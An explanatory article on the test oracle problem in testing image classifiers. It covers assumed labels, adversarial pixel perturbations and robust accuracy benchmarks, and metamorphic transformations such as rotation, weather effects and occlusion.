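# Testing Image Classifiers with Generated Images and the Test Oracle Problem

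## What a test oracle is and why image classifiers lack one

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a test input. The tester runs a program on the input and records a failure if the result differs from the oracle's answer. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct output when no trusted answer is available. Image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and output one label from a fixed list, have this problem when tested on pictures that no person has labelled. Software engineering researchers have built many tools that generate such pictures, because hand-labelled collections are small and a classifier in use will receive images unlike anything in them.

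To test a classifier of handwritten digits, a test generator (a program that makes new test images) might alter an image that a person has labelled 9 and feed the result to the classifier, which outputs 4. The tester assumed that the altered image would still show a 9, so the test counts as a failure. Somebody then looks at the image. If it still shows a 9, the classifier made a mistake. If the loop of the 9 has opened at the top, so that anyone would read a 4, the classifier was right and the tester's assumption was wrong. If the image shows a smudge that isn't a digit, no label would have been correct. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of each case. All three images have the expected label 9 and were misclassified, but a human reader would see a 9 in only one of them.

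### Oracles in software testing

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 text quoted by the software testing site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, which could be a table, values worked out by hand, the results of a simulation, or even an informal description of what the program should do.

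The oracle for a program that squares its input is easy to write. It accepts the output o for the input i whenever o = i², and this formula covers every possible test. Most programs have no such formula. In her 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs", Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Some of these programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Weyuker's partial remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same task and run on the same input. If the two outputs disagree, at least one program is wrong.

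Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. D may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records. They compare D with an imaginary ground truth oracle G that is always right. D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts, so an unsound oracle accepts some errors. D is complete if it accepts everything that G accepts. An incomplete oracle can raise false alarms, such as rejecting the correct answer when the altered digit has become a 4 but the tester still assumes the label is 9.

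The same survey sorts 694 publications on oracles from the years 1978 to 2012 by where the verdict comes from:

- 317 concern specified oracles, which rest on a formal specification of the program's behaviour.
- 245 concern derived oracles, which testers build from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or known relations between its outputs.
- 76 concern implicit oracles, which catch obvious trouble such as a crash.
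- 56 concern situations with no automatic oracle, where the aim is to save human effort.

Most of this doesn't apply well to image classifiers. Nobody has a formal specification of which arrangements of pixels make a 9; if one existed, a programmer could code it. Crashes don't help either, because a classifier accepts any array of numbers of the right shape. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts a square-root function, which is supposed to raise an exception when it receives a negative number, with a classifier of animal pictures, which outputs the name of an animal even when it receives a picture of a car. Methods for testing classifiers on new images therefore use derived oracles and human judgment.

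Researchers have recently also studied large language models as possible test oracles, though so far mainly for conventional programs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic review, covers 83 studies, most from 2025 or later. Of these, 54 target general-purpose software and two target machine learning or deep learning systems.

### Notation, and why the ideal oracle is out of reach

The notation here follows Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, with small simplifications. Let X be the set of all possible input images and Y the set of labels. The ideal oracle O assigns to each image x its correct label O(x). The classifier under test, f, is a neural network that its developers trained on examples of images with their labels in the hope that it would approximate O. For every label y the network computes a confidence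 f_y(x), a number between 0 and 1, and the confidences for one image add up to 1. Its output f(x) is the label with the highest confidence. If the network gives 0.55 to 4 and 0.40 to 9, then f(x) = 4, however narrow the margin. The classifier fails on x when

f(x) ≠ O(x).

Testers look for failures because a failure points to a fault, a lasting defect in the classifier such as relying on an irrelevant part of the image.

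Nobody can apply this definition directly, because O is not available as a program. Dunn and colleagues observe that if it were, there would be no need to train an approximation of it. An image classifier is therefore a clear example of what Weyuker called a non-testable program. It exists to label images that nobody has labelled, so for the inputs that matter most, there is no known label to check its output against.

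MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 labelled images of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels. The number of possible images in that format is therefore 256 to the power of 784, or about 10 to the power of 1,888. Nearly all of them look like static. A person would recognise only a tiny fraction as digits, and the 70,000 labelled images are a tiny part of that fraction.

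A person can read a digit, and for most image tasks human judgement is the closest thing to O that exists, but people can't practically label every image that a test generator produces. A generator that searches for errors may produce thousands of images before it finds one that the classifier gets wrong, and it needs an expected label for each image to measure whether it is getting closer. In the 2024 comparison by Maryam and colleagues, each search could run for 250 rounds with 25 images per round, or up to 6,250 images from a single starting point, and each generator had up to 100 starting points. The 364 people recruited to judge images saw only those that the classifier had got wrong. During the search, the generators had to use an assumed label instead of human judgement.

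### The held-out test set and its limits

Machine learning developers usually avoid the oracle problem by testing only on images that already have labels. They train the classifier on most of a labelled collection and hold out the rest. Because training excludes the held-out images, the classifier cannot have memorised them, and their labels serve as the oracle. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out images for which the classifier's output matches the label.

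Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, explain why this arrangement is odd by software engineering standards. The expected results for an ordinary program can come from someone who had no part in writing it. A classifier trained on labelled examples can't be built until the labels exist, and the same labelling effort supplies the labels for both training and testing. A perfectly trained classifier would reproduce that labelling, including its mistakes.

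A held-out set comes from the same source as the training data, so accuracy on it measures performance only on that kind of data. Suppose most photographs of castles in a collection have cloudy skies and most photographs of palaces have clear ones. A classifier that tells the two apart by the sky will do well on both the training and held-out photographs, because both sets follow this pattern. A picture of a castle under a clear sky would expose the fault, but the collection may contain hardly any.

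The mix of classes can also be lopsided. Liem and Panichella examined the 2012 edition of the ImageNet challenge, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories and more than 1.2 million training images. More than 100 of the categories are dog breeds, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions. That is a reasonable aim for a competition, but dogs make up less than a tenth of what people normally see around them.

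The labels themselves are the other weak point. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known networks on the 50,000 validation images of the same benchmark and found 2,269 images, or 4.5 percent, for which none of the networks included the official label in its five most confident guesses. These cases are suspicious, but 4.5 percent is not the rate of label errors, because some of the images are merely hard and the count misses any wrong label that the networks have learned to reproduce. Still, each network had a top-five accuracy above 90 percent, so it missed fewer than 5,000 images, and the shared misses make up more than 45 percent of its total. The oracle itself therefore needs checking for a good part of what the benchmark records as error.

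One image is labeled "bucket", but all four networks output "baseball" with a confidence of 1.0 because the baseball is more conspicuous. Another is labeled "kneepad", but the standard cropping step removes the kneepad and leaves a white patch, so the networks never received the object that the human annotator saw. "Velvet" is a material and hardly an object, and for 18 of its 50 images no network ranked the label in its top five. The benchmark also treats "laptop" and "notebook" as separate classes, and the four networks together confused the pair 114 times, though it is hard to say in what sense they were wrong.

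*AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex* (Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati, 2025) notes that training algorithms can tolerate moderate noise in the labels, which is why developers accept large training sets whose labels fall well short of perfect accuracy. One wrong label among a million in a training set has little effect, but a wrong label in a test gives a wrong verdict on that test. A tester who collects only the failures will therefore collect a disproportionate number of wrong labels.

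### Valid images, preserved labels and true failures

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepNaqqal* that automatically generated inputs come without ground-truth labels, so the tester lacks even the imperfect labels of a benchmark. Instead, the tester assumes a label for each generated image, usually the label of the seed, which is the image the generator started from. An apparent failure is a test image on which the classifier's output differs from the assumed label. The tester must then determine separately whether the image is valid, whether the assumed label is right, and whether the classifier's output is wrong.

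Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human can confidently assign a label from the task's list. Validity therefore depends on the task: a sharp photograph of a car is valid for a vehicle classifier but not for an animal classifier. It also depends on human judgement rather than a formula, and people will sometimes disagree about a blurred house number.

Realism is different from validity. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally modified picture of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but is valid because it is still recognisable as an animal. A photograph of a car is realistic but invalid as an input to an animal classifier. Realism matters when testing how a classifier will behave on images from a particular camera, but whether a test has a right answer depends only on validity.

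Label preservation is the property that a changed image still has the true label of its seed. An image can be valid and fail on this count, like the 9 that has turned into a good 4. A true failure is an apparent failure whose image is valid and whose assumed label is correct; Riccio and Tonella speak of a "true misclassification". The possible outcomes for a digit that the tester assumes to be a 9 look like this:

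| What a person sees | Classifier's output | Test result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | fails | True failure |
| 4 | 4 | fails | The classifier is right and the assumed label is wrong |
| 7 | 4 | fails | The classifier and the assumed label are both wrong |
| No digit | 4 | fails | The image is invalid and has no correct label |
| 4 | 9 | passes | The classifier is wrong and the test misses it |

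The classifier did make a mistake on the image that has become a 7, but the tester recorded the wrong one. A developer who added the image to the training data with the label 9 would be training the network on a wrong label. The error that is counted as a success is easier to overlook. Most studies of test generators ask people to judge only the images that the classifier appeared to get wrong, so they measure false alarms but provide little evidence about errors hidden by a wrong assumed label.

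False alarms alone can spoil a comparison of testing tools. A generator that turns digits into smudges will produce many apparent failures, so a simple count will make it look like an excellent tool. *DeepNaqqal* warns that misclassified invalid images inflate the results and give the tester little to act on. The effect can be large, since in Riccio and Tonella's experiment on house numbers, people found that on average only 38 percent of the valid images had kept their label.

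### Models that generate images

Early test generators edited the pixels of existing pictures. The most advanced ones now use generative AI to produce their inputs, according to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026). A generative model is a neural network trained on a collection of images to make new ones of the same kind. It turns a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture, and a small change in those numbers can alter the pose, colour or style of its subject.

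A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images and keeps the latent vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. As a result, neighbouring vectors tend to produce similar images.

A generative adversarial network consists of two competing networks that improve in response to each other during training. The generator makes images from random latent vectors, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. The generated images are often sharper than an autoencoder's, but training is less stable, and the generator may produce only a narrow range of images.

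A diffusion model learns from images to which its developers have added noise, step by step, until almost only noise is left. It learns to reverse this process, so it can turn pure noise into a new image. The images are high quality, but generating them is slow. For MNIST digits, Maryam and colleagues measured just under a second per image for a diffusion model, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for either of the other designs.

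The assumed label has a different source in each of their set-ups. With the autoencoder, they encoded a test image that a person had already labelled, and the new image inherited that label. Their adversarial networks were conditional, so the generator receives a class label along with the latent vector and has learned to produce an image of that class. The diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion, took a written prompt that named the class. In the last two cases no person has labelled the starting image, so a tester who requests a 9 is trusting the generator to have produced one.

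That trust is one of several substitutes for O now in use. A tester can instead start with a labelled image and change each pixel so little that the label is very unlikely to change. Metamorphic testing applies a transformation with a known effect on the label, such as slightly rotating a photograph. A tester can also run several classifiers on a new image without labelling it and investigate any disagreement, which applies Weyuker's pseudo-oracle to neural networks.

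## Changing pixels within a fixed bound

The most common substitute for the ideal oracle is to set a small limit on how far the pixels of a labelled seed may change and assume that the label stays the same within that limit. Security researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an image altered this way to cause an error, and they study what an attacker could do with one. Software testers use the same technique to look for faults.

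### The assumption in formal terms

Dunn and colleagues describe the method with two functions. The perturbation function t(x, p) takes an image x and a parameter p and returns a new image. The similarity constraint d(p) returns true or false, and whenever it returns true, the new image must have the same correct label as the old one:

O(t(x, p)) = O(x) for every image x.

For direct changes to pixels, p is a list with one number for each pixel value, and t(x, p) = x + p.

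If a constraint has this property, it solves the oracle problem for the images it accepts. Suppose d(p) is true and f(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x), so the classifier's output on the new image differs from the seed's label. The constraint guarantees that O(x) is also the correct label of the new image, so the output is wrong, and nobody has to look at the new image to know it.

This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the constraint. A constraint that permits no change meets the definition but yields no tests. Whether any looser constraint meets it depends on how people would label images they haven't seen. In practice, the tester picks a small number ε (epsilon) and lets d(p) be true whenever the size of p is at most ε.

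### Measuring the size of a change

Testers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step between neighbouring brightness levels is 1/255. They then measure a change p = (p₁, …, pₙ) with one of two norms:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖p‖∞ = max |pᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖p‖₂ = √(p₁² + … + pₙ²).

A limit on the l-infinity norm lets every value change, but none by more than ε. A limit on the l2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes, which can be spread over the whole image or concentrated in one place. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Shifting all of them by 8/255, about 3 percent of the range, gives an l-infinity norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives nearly the same l2 norm, 1.73, but an l-infinity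 norm of 1, the largest possible.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified very small bounds by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so such a difference should not affect a classifier's output. The label assumption is very safe at that scale, but the bounds in common use are larger. They are 8/255 for small colour photographs and up to 16/255, or an l2 norm of 3, for ImageNet.

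### Why tiny changes can add up

Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights average 0.01 in absolute size. A tester who wants to raise the score adds 8/255 to every value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from every value with a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

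(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

A picture with a score of −0.5 would move to about +0.46, and the output would switch from "dog" to "cat", even though no value changed by more than 3 percent of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for this shift as εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of values. The shift grows with n, while the largest change to any one value stays at ε.

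Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has an absolute value of 0.01 and the tester chooses the direction of each pixel change by coin toss, the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. A tester who adds random noise to images will therefore miss most of these failures.

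Deep networks are not linear, so the example only gives an intuition. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how network outputs vary along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, and found more bends in that direction than in random ones. It concluded that this evidence contradicts the central assumption of the linear explanation. The method Goodfellow and colleagues derived from that explanation nevertheless works well.

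### Searching with the gradient

In a deep network, the tester uses the gradient in place of the weights. The tester first chooses a loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the expected label y. A common choice is −log f_y(x). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The tester keeps the network's weights fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the pixels and raise the loss, whereas developers use gradients to adjust the weights and lower it.

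The standard search, projected gradient descent, works like this:

1. Start with a small random change p that lies within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image x + p.
3. Move every value of p by a fixed step α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Cut any value of p that has gone beyond ε back to ε, or beyond −ε back to −ε. Also cut back any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.
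5. Run the classifier on x + p. If the output is no longer y, record a failure. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allotted number of rounds runs out.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

p ← proj(p + α · sign(∇L(f(x + p), y))),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and "proj" the cutting back. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value can travel from no change to the edge of the bound in four rounds.

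Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. They applied it to MNIST digits with a bound of 0.25, which they considered fair because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. One type of neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

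This procedure doesn't check whether the altered image still belongs to class y. The search can make any change within the bound that raises the loss for the assumed label. If drawing a faint 4 over a 9 is the easiest way to change the classifier's output, the search will do that.

### DLFuzz, a testing tool for a single network

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes a software testing tool built around gradient search. The tool is named after fuzzing, which means running a program on many mutated inputs to provoke errors. An earlier tool, DeepXplore, needed several networks built for the same task to compare their answers. DLFuzz needs only one because it compares that network's outputs before and after the image is changed. If the outputs differ and the correct label has not changed, at least one output must be wrong.

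The seed doesn't need a hand-made label, but the comparison alone can't show which of the two outputs is wrong. It also misses cases where the network gives both images the same wrong label.

DLFuzz changes the pixels so as to increase

(c₁ + … + c_k) − c + λ(n₁ + … + n_m).

Here c is the network's confidence in its original output, and c₁ to c_k are its confidences in the k next most likely labels, where k is four by default. The remaining terms are the outputs of ten selected neurons. Guo and colleagues included them to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, and λ sets the weight of this goal.

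The program keeps an altered image as a new seed if it increases coverage enough and lies within a distance of 0.02 of the original, by an l2 measure. The published algorithm applies this limit only when choosing new seeds. It records an error as soon as the output changes, so the images it records can exceed the limit. For two of the digit networks, the recorded images had average distances of 0.27 and 0.28.

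Guo and colleagues tested three digit networks and three ImageNet networks with 20 images each. On the ImageNet network VGG-16, their tool DLFuzz found 89 failing images and DeepXplore found 13. On the digit network LeNet-1, DLFuzz found 47 and DeepXplore found 20. The researchers looked at all 366 failing images from DLFuzz and found that the subject had not changed in any of them. This supports the label assumption, though the researchers were judging the output of their own tool.

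### Harmless changes that the bound excludes

A small bound keeps the label correct by excluding nearly all the usual differences between two pictures of the same thing. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a dog that moves to another spot on a lawn. The picture still shows a dog, but many pixels have changed from fur to grass or from grass to fur. Suppose the photograph measures 512 by 512 pixels and the dog covers a square of 100 by 100. If the dog moves to a spot that doesn't overlap the old one, 20,000 pixels change, or 60,000 colour values. If those values change by 0.3 each, a plausible average, the l2 norm of the change is about 73, while a usual limit is 3.

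Tests within the bound can therefore expose only a classifier's sensitivity to tiny pixel changes. The classifier that tells castles from palaces by the sky could pass all of them, because replacing a cloudy sky with a clear one takes a much larger change.

Riccio and Tonella add that the altered images look more like an attacker's work than anything a working camera would record. They consider tools such as DLFuzz more relevant to security testing than to checking whether a classifier works in ordinary use. These tools also depend heavily on the choice of seeds, since they can't produce images that differ much from the seeds.

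Raising the bound doesn't solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a picture's content has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an l2 change of 19. When they instead added random noise with the same l2 norm to the original, the goldfinch was still easy to recognise. An l2 bound large enough to allow the noisy image therefore also allows the pineapple image.

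Tramèr and colleagues define a distance measure as aligned with the oracle if, for any image, every image with the same label is closer to it than every image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Testers therefore still face the oracle problem when they choose a distance measure.

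### Label changes that the bound allows

A bound can also be loose enough to allow changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered within the bound so that the correct label changes but the classifier's output does not. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers they describe as excessively invariant still output 3. A tester who assumes that the label is still 3 would record this wrong output as a pass.

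To make such images automatically, the researchers took an MNIST digit and searched the collection for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then altered the original towards that digit within the bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70 percent of the judges gave it the same new label.

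With an l-infinity bound of 0.3, the label changed for 21 percent of the automatically altered digits. With a bound of 0.4, it changed for 37 percent of the digits altered automatically and 88 percent of those altered by hand. The judges all gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 untouched digits.

One network in the experiment came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 percent of the MNIST test digits, no change within a bound of 0.4 could move its output away from the original label. On the automatically altered digits, the output matched the original label 96 percent of the time but matched the human judges only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it matched the human judges 12 percent of the time, about the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the output stays the same, and for many of these images the output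 should have changed.

Networks trained to resist small changes did worse here than an ordinary network. Among the digits that had gained a new label at a bound of 0.3, the ordinary network's label matched the judges' label on 33 percent. A network trained to resist changes of that size matched on none, because it had learned to ignore differences that people use to tell digits apart.

These bounds are roughly ten times the 8/255 that is usual for colour photographs, so the percentages don't apply directly to them. At 8/255, the best evidence comes from the networks most robust to pixel changes.

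### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

The main defence against these failures is adversarial training, in which developers run the gradient search during training and train the network on the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames this as choosing the weights that give the lowest loss under the worst change the bound allows. The altered images keep the labels of their originals, so training relies on the same oracle assumption as the test. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to replacing a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

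Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which f(x + p) = O(x) for every p within the bound. They cannot try every p, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of the gradient search. The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which accounts for stronger attacks on particular networks.

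RobustBench's ranking with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, with an l-infinity bound of 8/255. In April 2026 the leading network had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and labelled 93.68 percent of the unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard labels 94.78 percent of the unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading network has a robust accuracy of 42.66 percent.

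Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 adversarially trained networks from four of the leaderboard's rankings and compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The averages show what resistance to pixel changes costs on unaltered images:

| Images | Bound | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary networks on unaltered images |
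|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

A score of 73.71 percent means that the known attacks failed on that share of the test images. A better attack can lower the score. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, but 64.20 percent after researchers added an attack transferred from its base network. No attack within the bound can push accuracy below a proven figure, but the leaderboard's one entry marked as verifiably robust has a proven accuracy of 32.24 percent and labels fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

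The score also applies only to the chosen norm and bound. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks under several norms and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. Robust accuracy does not give the error rate to expect in use either, because it is based on the worst change an attack can find for each image, and ordinary photographs rarely contain such changes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who developed the leading network, also checked the assumed labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three team members and the language model GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack. The team accepted an image as a fair test if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the apparent failures (28 percent) were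 not fair tests.

For 39 percent of those 727 images, most human judges chose the same class as the network instead of the original one, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The rest mostly showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues call all 727 images invalid, but under Riccio and Tonella's definition, the recognisable ones are valid images whose original labels no longer apply.

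Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. The team also estimated that people would correctly label 90.46 percent of the full attacked test set, assuming they could label every image that the network got right. Even a classifier that matched human judgement would therefore appear to fail on nearly a tenth of the images. There were only three judges, all from one research team, and the pictures are tiny, but each judge did at least 21 points worse on the attacked images than on the originals.

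The oracle's reliability therefore depends on the classifier under test. An ordinary network's output changes after tiny edits that leave the picture looking the same, so most of its failures are probably real, as the check of DLFuzz's images suggests. If a network resists such edits, the search must alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been robustly trained. As a classifier improves on this test, more of its remaining failures will come from wrong labels.

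## Transformations with a known effect on the label

In metamorphic testing, the tester picks a kind of change whose effect on the correct answer is already known, such as dimming a photograph, and checks that the classifier's output changes or stays the same accordingly. The method doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so it can test harmless changes that a small bound would exclude, such as a dog moving across a lawn.

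### From the sine function to images

Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and the tester has no trusted value for the sine of 1.234. The tester does know that sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the program should give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

This is the usual textbook example, but the method began with other programs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers tend to set aside tests that reveal no error, and proposed using them to build new ones. Their first example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a faulty version correctly reports 25 at position 6. When the tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, the program finds neither. Another program finds the shortest route between two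 points. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a.

The tester's original input, such as 1.234, is the source test, and the new input made from it is the follow-up test. A metamorphic relation consists of an input transformation, which turns the source input into the follow-up input, and an output relation, which the two outputs must satisfy. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function that the program should compute. If the property were only usually true, a violation would not prove that the program has a fault.

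For an image classifier, let T be the transformation and g its known effect on the label. The relation is

O(T(x)) = g(O(x)),

and the tester checks whether

f(T(x)) = g(f(x)).

If the classifier f labels both images correctly, then f(T(x)) = O(T(x)) = g(O(x)) = g(f(x)), and the check succeeds. A failed check therefore means f is wrong about at least one of the two images, provided that T has the effect g.

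### Same label or a specified change

Most relations for images require the label to stay the same, so g does nothing and the check is f(T(x)) = f(x). A pixel change within a fixed bound is a special case. Other relations require a particular change in the output. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing software that detects traffic lights, uses both kinds. Adding rain or a camera effect to a street scene must not change the detected lights. If the tool moves a traffic light or switches it from red to green, the output must change to match.

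The output relation can be weaker than equality. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that detects lesions in medical images. If the tester extends an image with an independent region, the program should still detect every lesion it detected before, and it may detect more.

Like DLFuzz, these checks have the great advantage of needing no label for the source image. A tester with a million unlabelled street photographs can darken each one slightly and count how often the output changes. The checks also share DLFuzz's weakness, because a classifier passes if it makes the same mistake on both images. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image passes every same-label test, and one that mistakes a castle for a palace will probably do so again when the photograph is slightly darker.

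Relations that require a specified change can catch some of these errors, but not all. The sine function also satisfies sin(π + x) = −sin(x), which requires the output to change sign, but a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sine relations. Fu and colleagues suggest testing each source input against several relations. In their experiments on seven conventional programs, test sets that did this more thoroughly usually exposed more faults.

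If the source image has a label, the tester can compare f(T(x)) with g(O(x)) instead of g(f(x)), which exposes the shared errors. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared the two approaches on text. Testing against labels found more faults overall but missed some that metamorphic testing found.

### Rotation, brightness and weather

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Its nine transformations cover most of the changes that testers still apply to whole images.

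Geometric transformations move the pixels. A shift adds a fixed amount to each coordinate, and a rotation by an angle q sends the point (u, v) to (u cos q − v sin q, u sin q + v cos q). Scaling resizes the picture, and shearing slants it. Photometric transformations change the pixels' values without moving them. A brightness change adds a constant to every value, and a contrast change multiplies every value by a constant. Blurring typically replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

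*DeepTest* layered Photoshop effects over the photographs to simulate rain and fog. *DeepRoad* (2018) instead used a generative adversarial network to change the weather in ordinary driving scenes, and reported thousands of inconsistent outputs from three driving networks. Newer test generators can also alter an image by changing its latent vector in a generative model.

The DeepTest experiment used three networks that had placed highly in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each outputs a steering angle, which the researchers scaled to run from −1 to 1. The simplest relation would require the same angle before and after the image changes. A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, though, so strict equality would raise many false alarms, while a generous tolerance would miss errors. The researchers settled on the condition

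(θ̂ − θ_T)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ is the labelled angle for the original photograph, θ_T is the network's output for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photographs, and the constant λ sets the tolerance. Because the condition includes θ̂, this version of the test still needs labels.

The number of errors the tool reports depends largely on λ. For simple transformations such as shifts and brightness changes, the tool in one setting reported 23,391 errors with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10.

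The researchers also had to decide how strong a transformation could be. They note that after a rotation of 30 degrees, nobody can define the correct steering angle without looking at the picture. For simple transformations, they therefore kept only the settings at which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes many unfair tests, but it can also remove tests that expose real faults. If a network steers badly whenever the image is slightly brighter, its average error will rise and the filter will discard that brightness setting.

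With λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 errors, 4,448 of them involving fog. A single network under fog accounted for 4,112, so the total is better evidence about that network than about driving networks in general. The researchers examined the reported errors and judged 130, or 2 percent, to be false alarms. The share was 8 percent for the simple transformations and below 1 percent for fog. They call this check subjective, and they were judging their own tool.

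Testers of vision systems still have to choose a tolerance. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in the software's output into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. It recommends that experts in the application set the thresholds. A classifier outputs a single label, so the tester can check whether it changed, but still has to decide how strongly to transform the image.

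### Hiding the object or the background

A change to the whole picture can't show which part of it the classifier relies on. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, therefore covered either the object or its surroundings with a plain colour, and tested two relations:

- When the colour hides the object, the classifier must output a different label, or the same label with less certainty. Certainty here is the gap between its highest and second-highest confidence.
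- When the colour hides the background, the classifier must still output the same label.

A classifier that recognises castles by their cloudy skies could fail both tests. It may still output "castle" when a grey box covers the building, and may stop doing so when grey covers the sky instead.

The researchers tested three networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using only the images that each network had labelled correctly. They located the object using rectangles that annotators had drawn for the collection. They made black, grey and white versions of each test, and counted a violation when at least two of the three broke the relation. Across the three networks, they found 1,392 violations with the object hidden and 15,198 with the background hidden.

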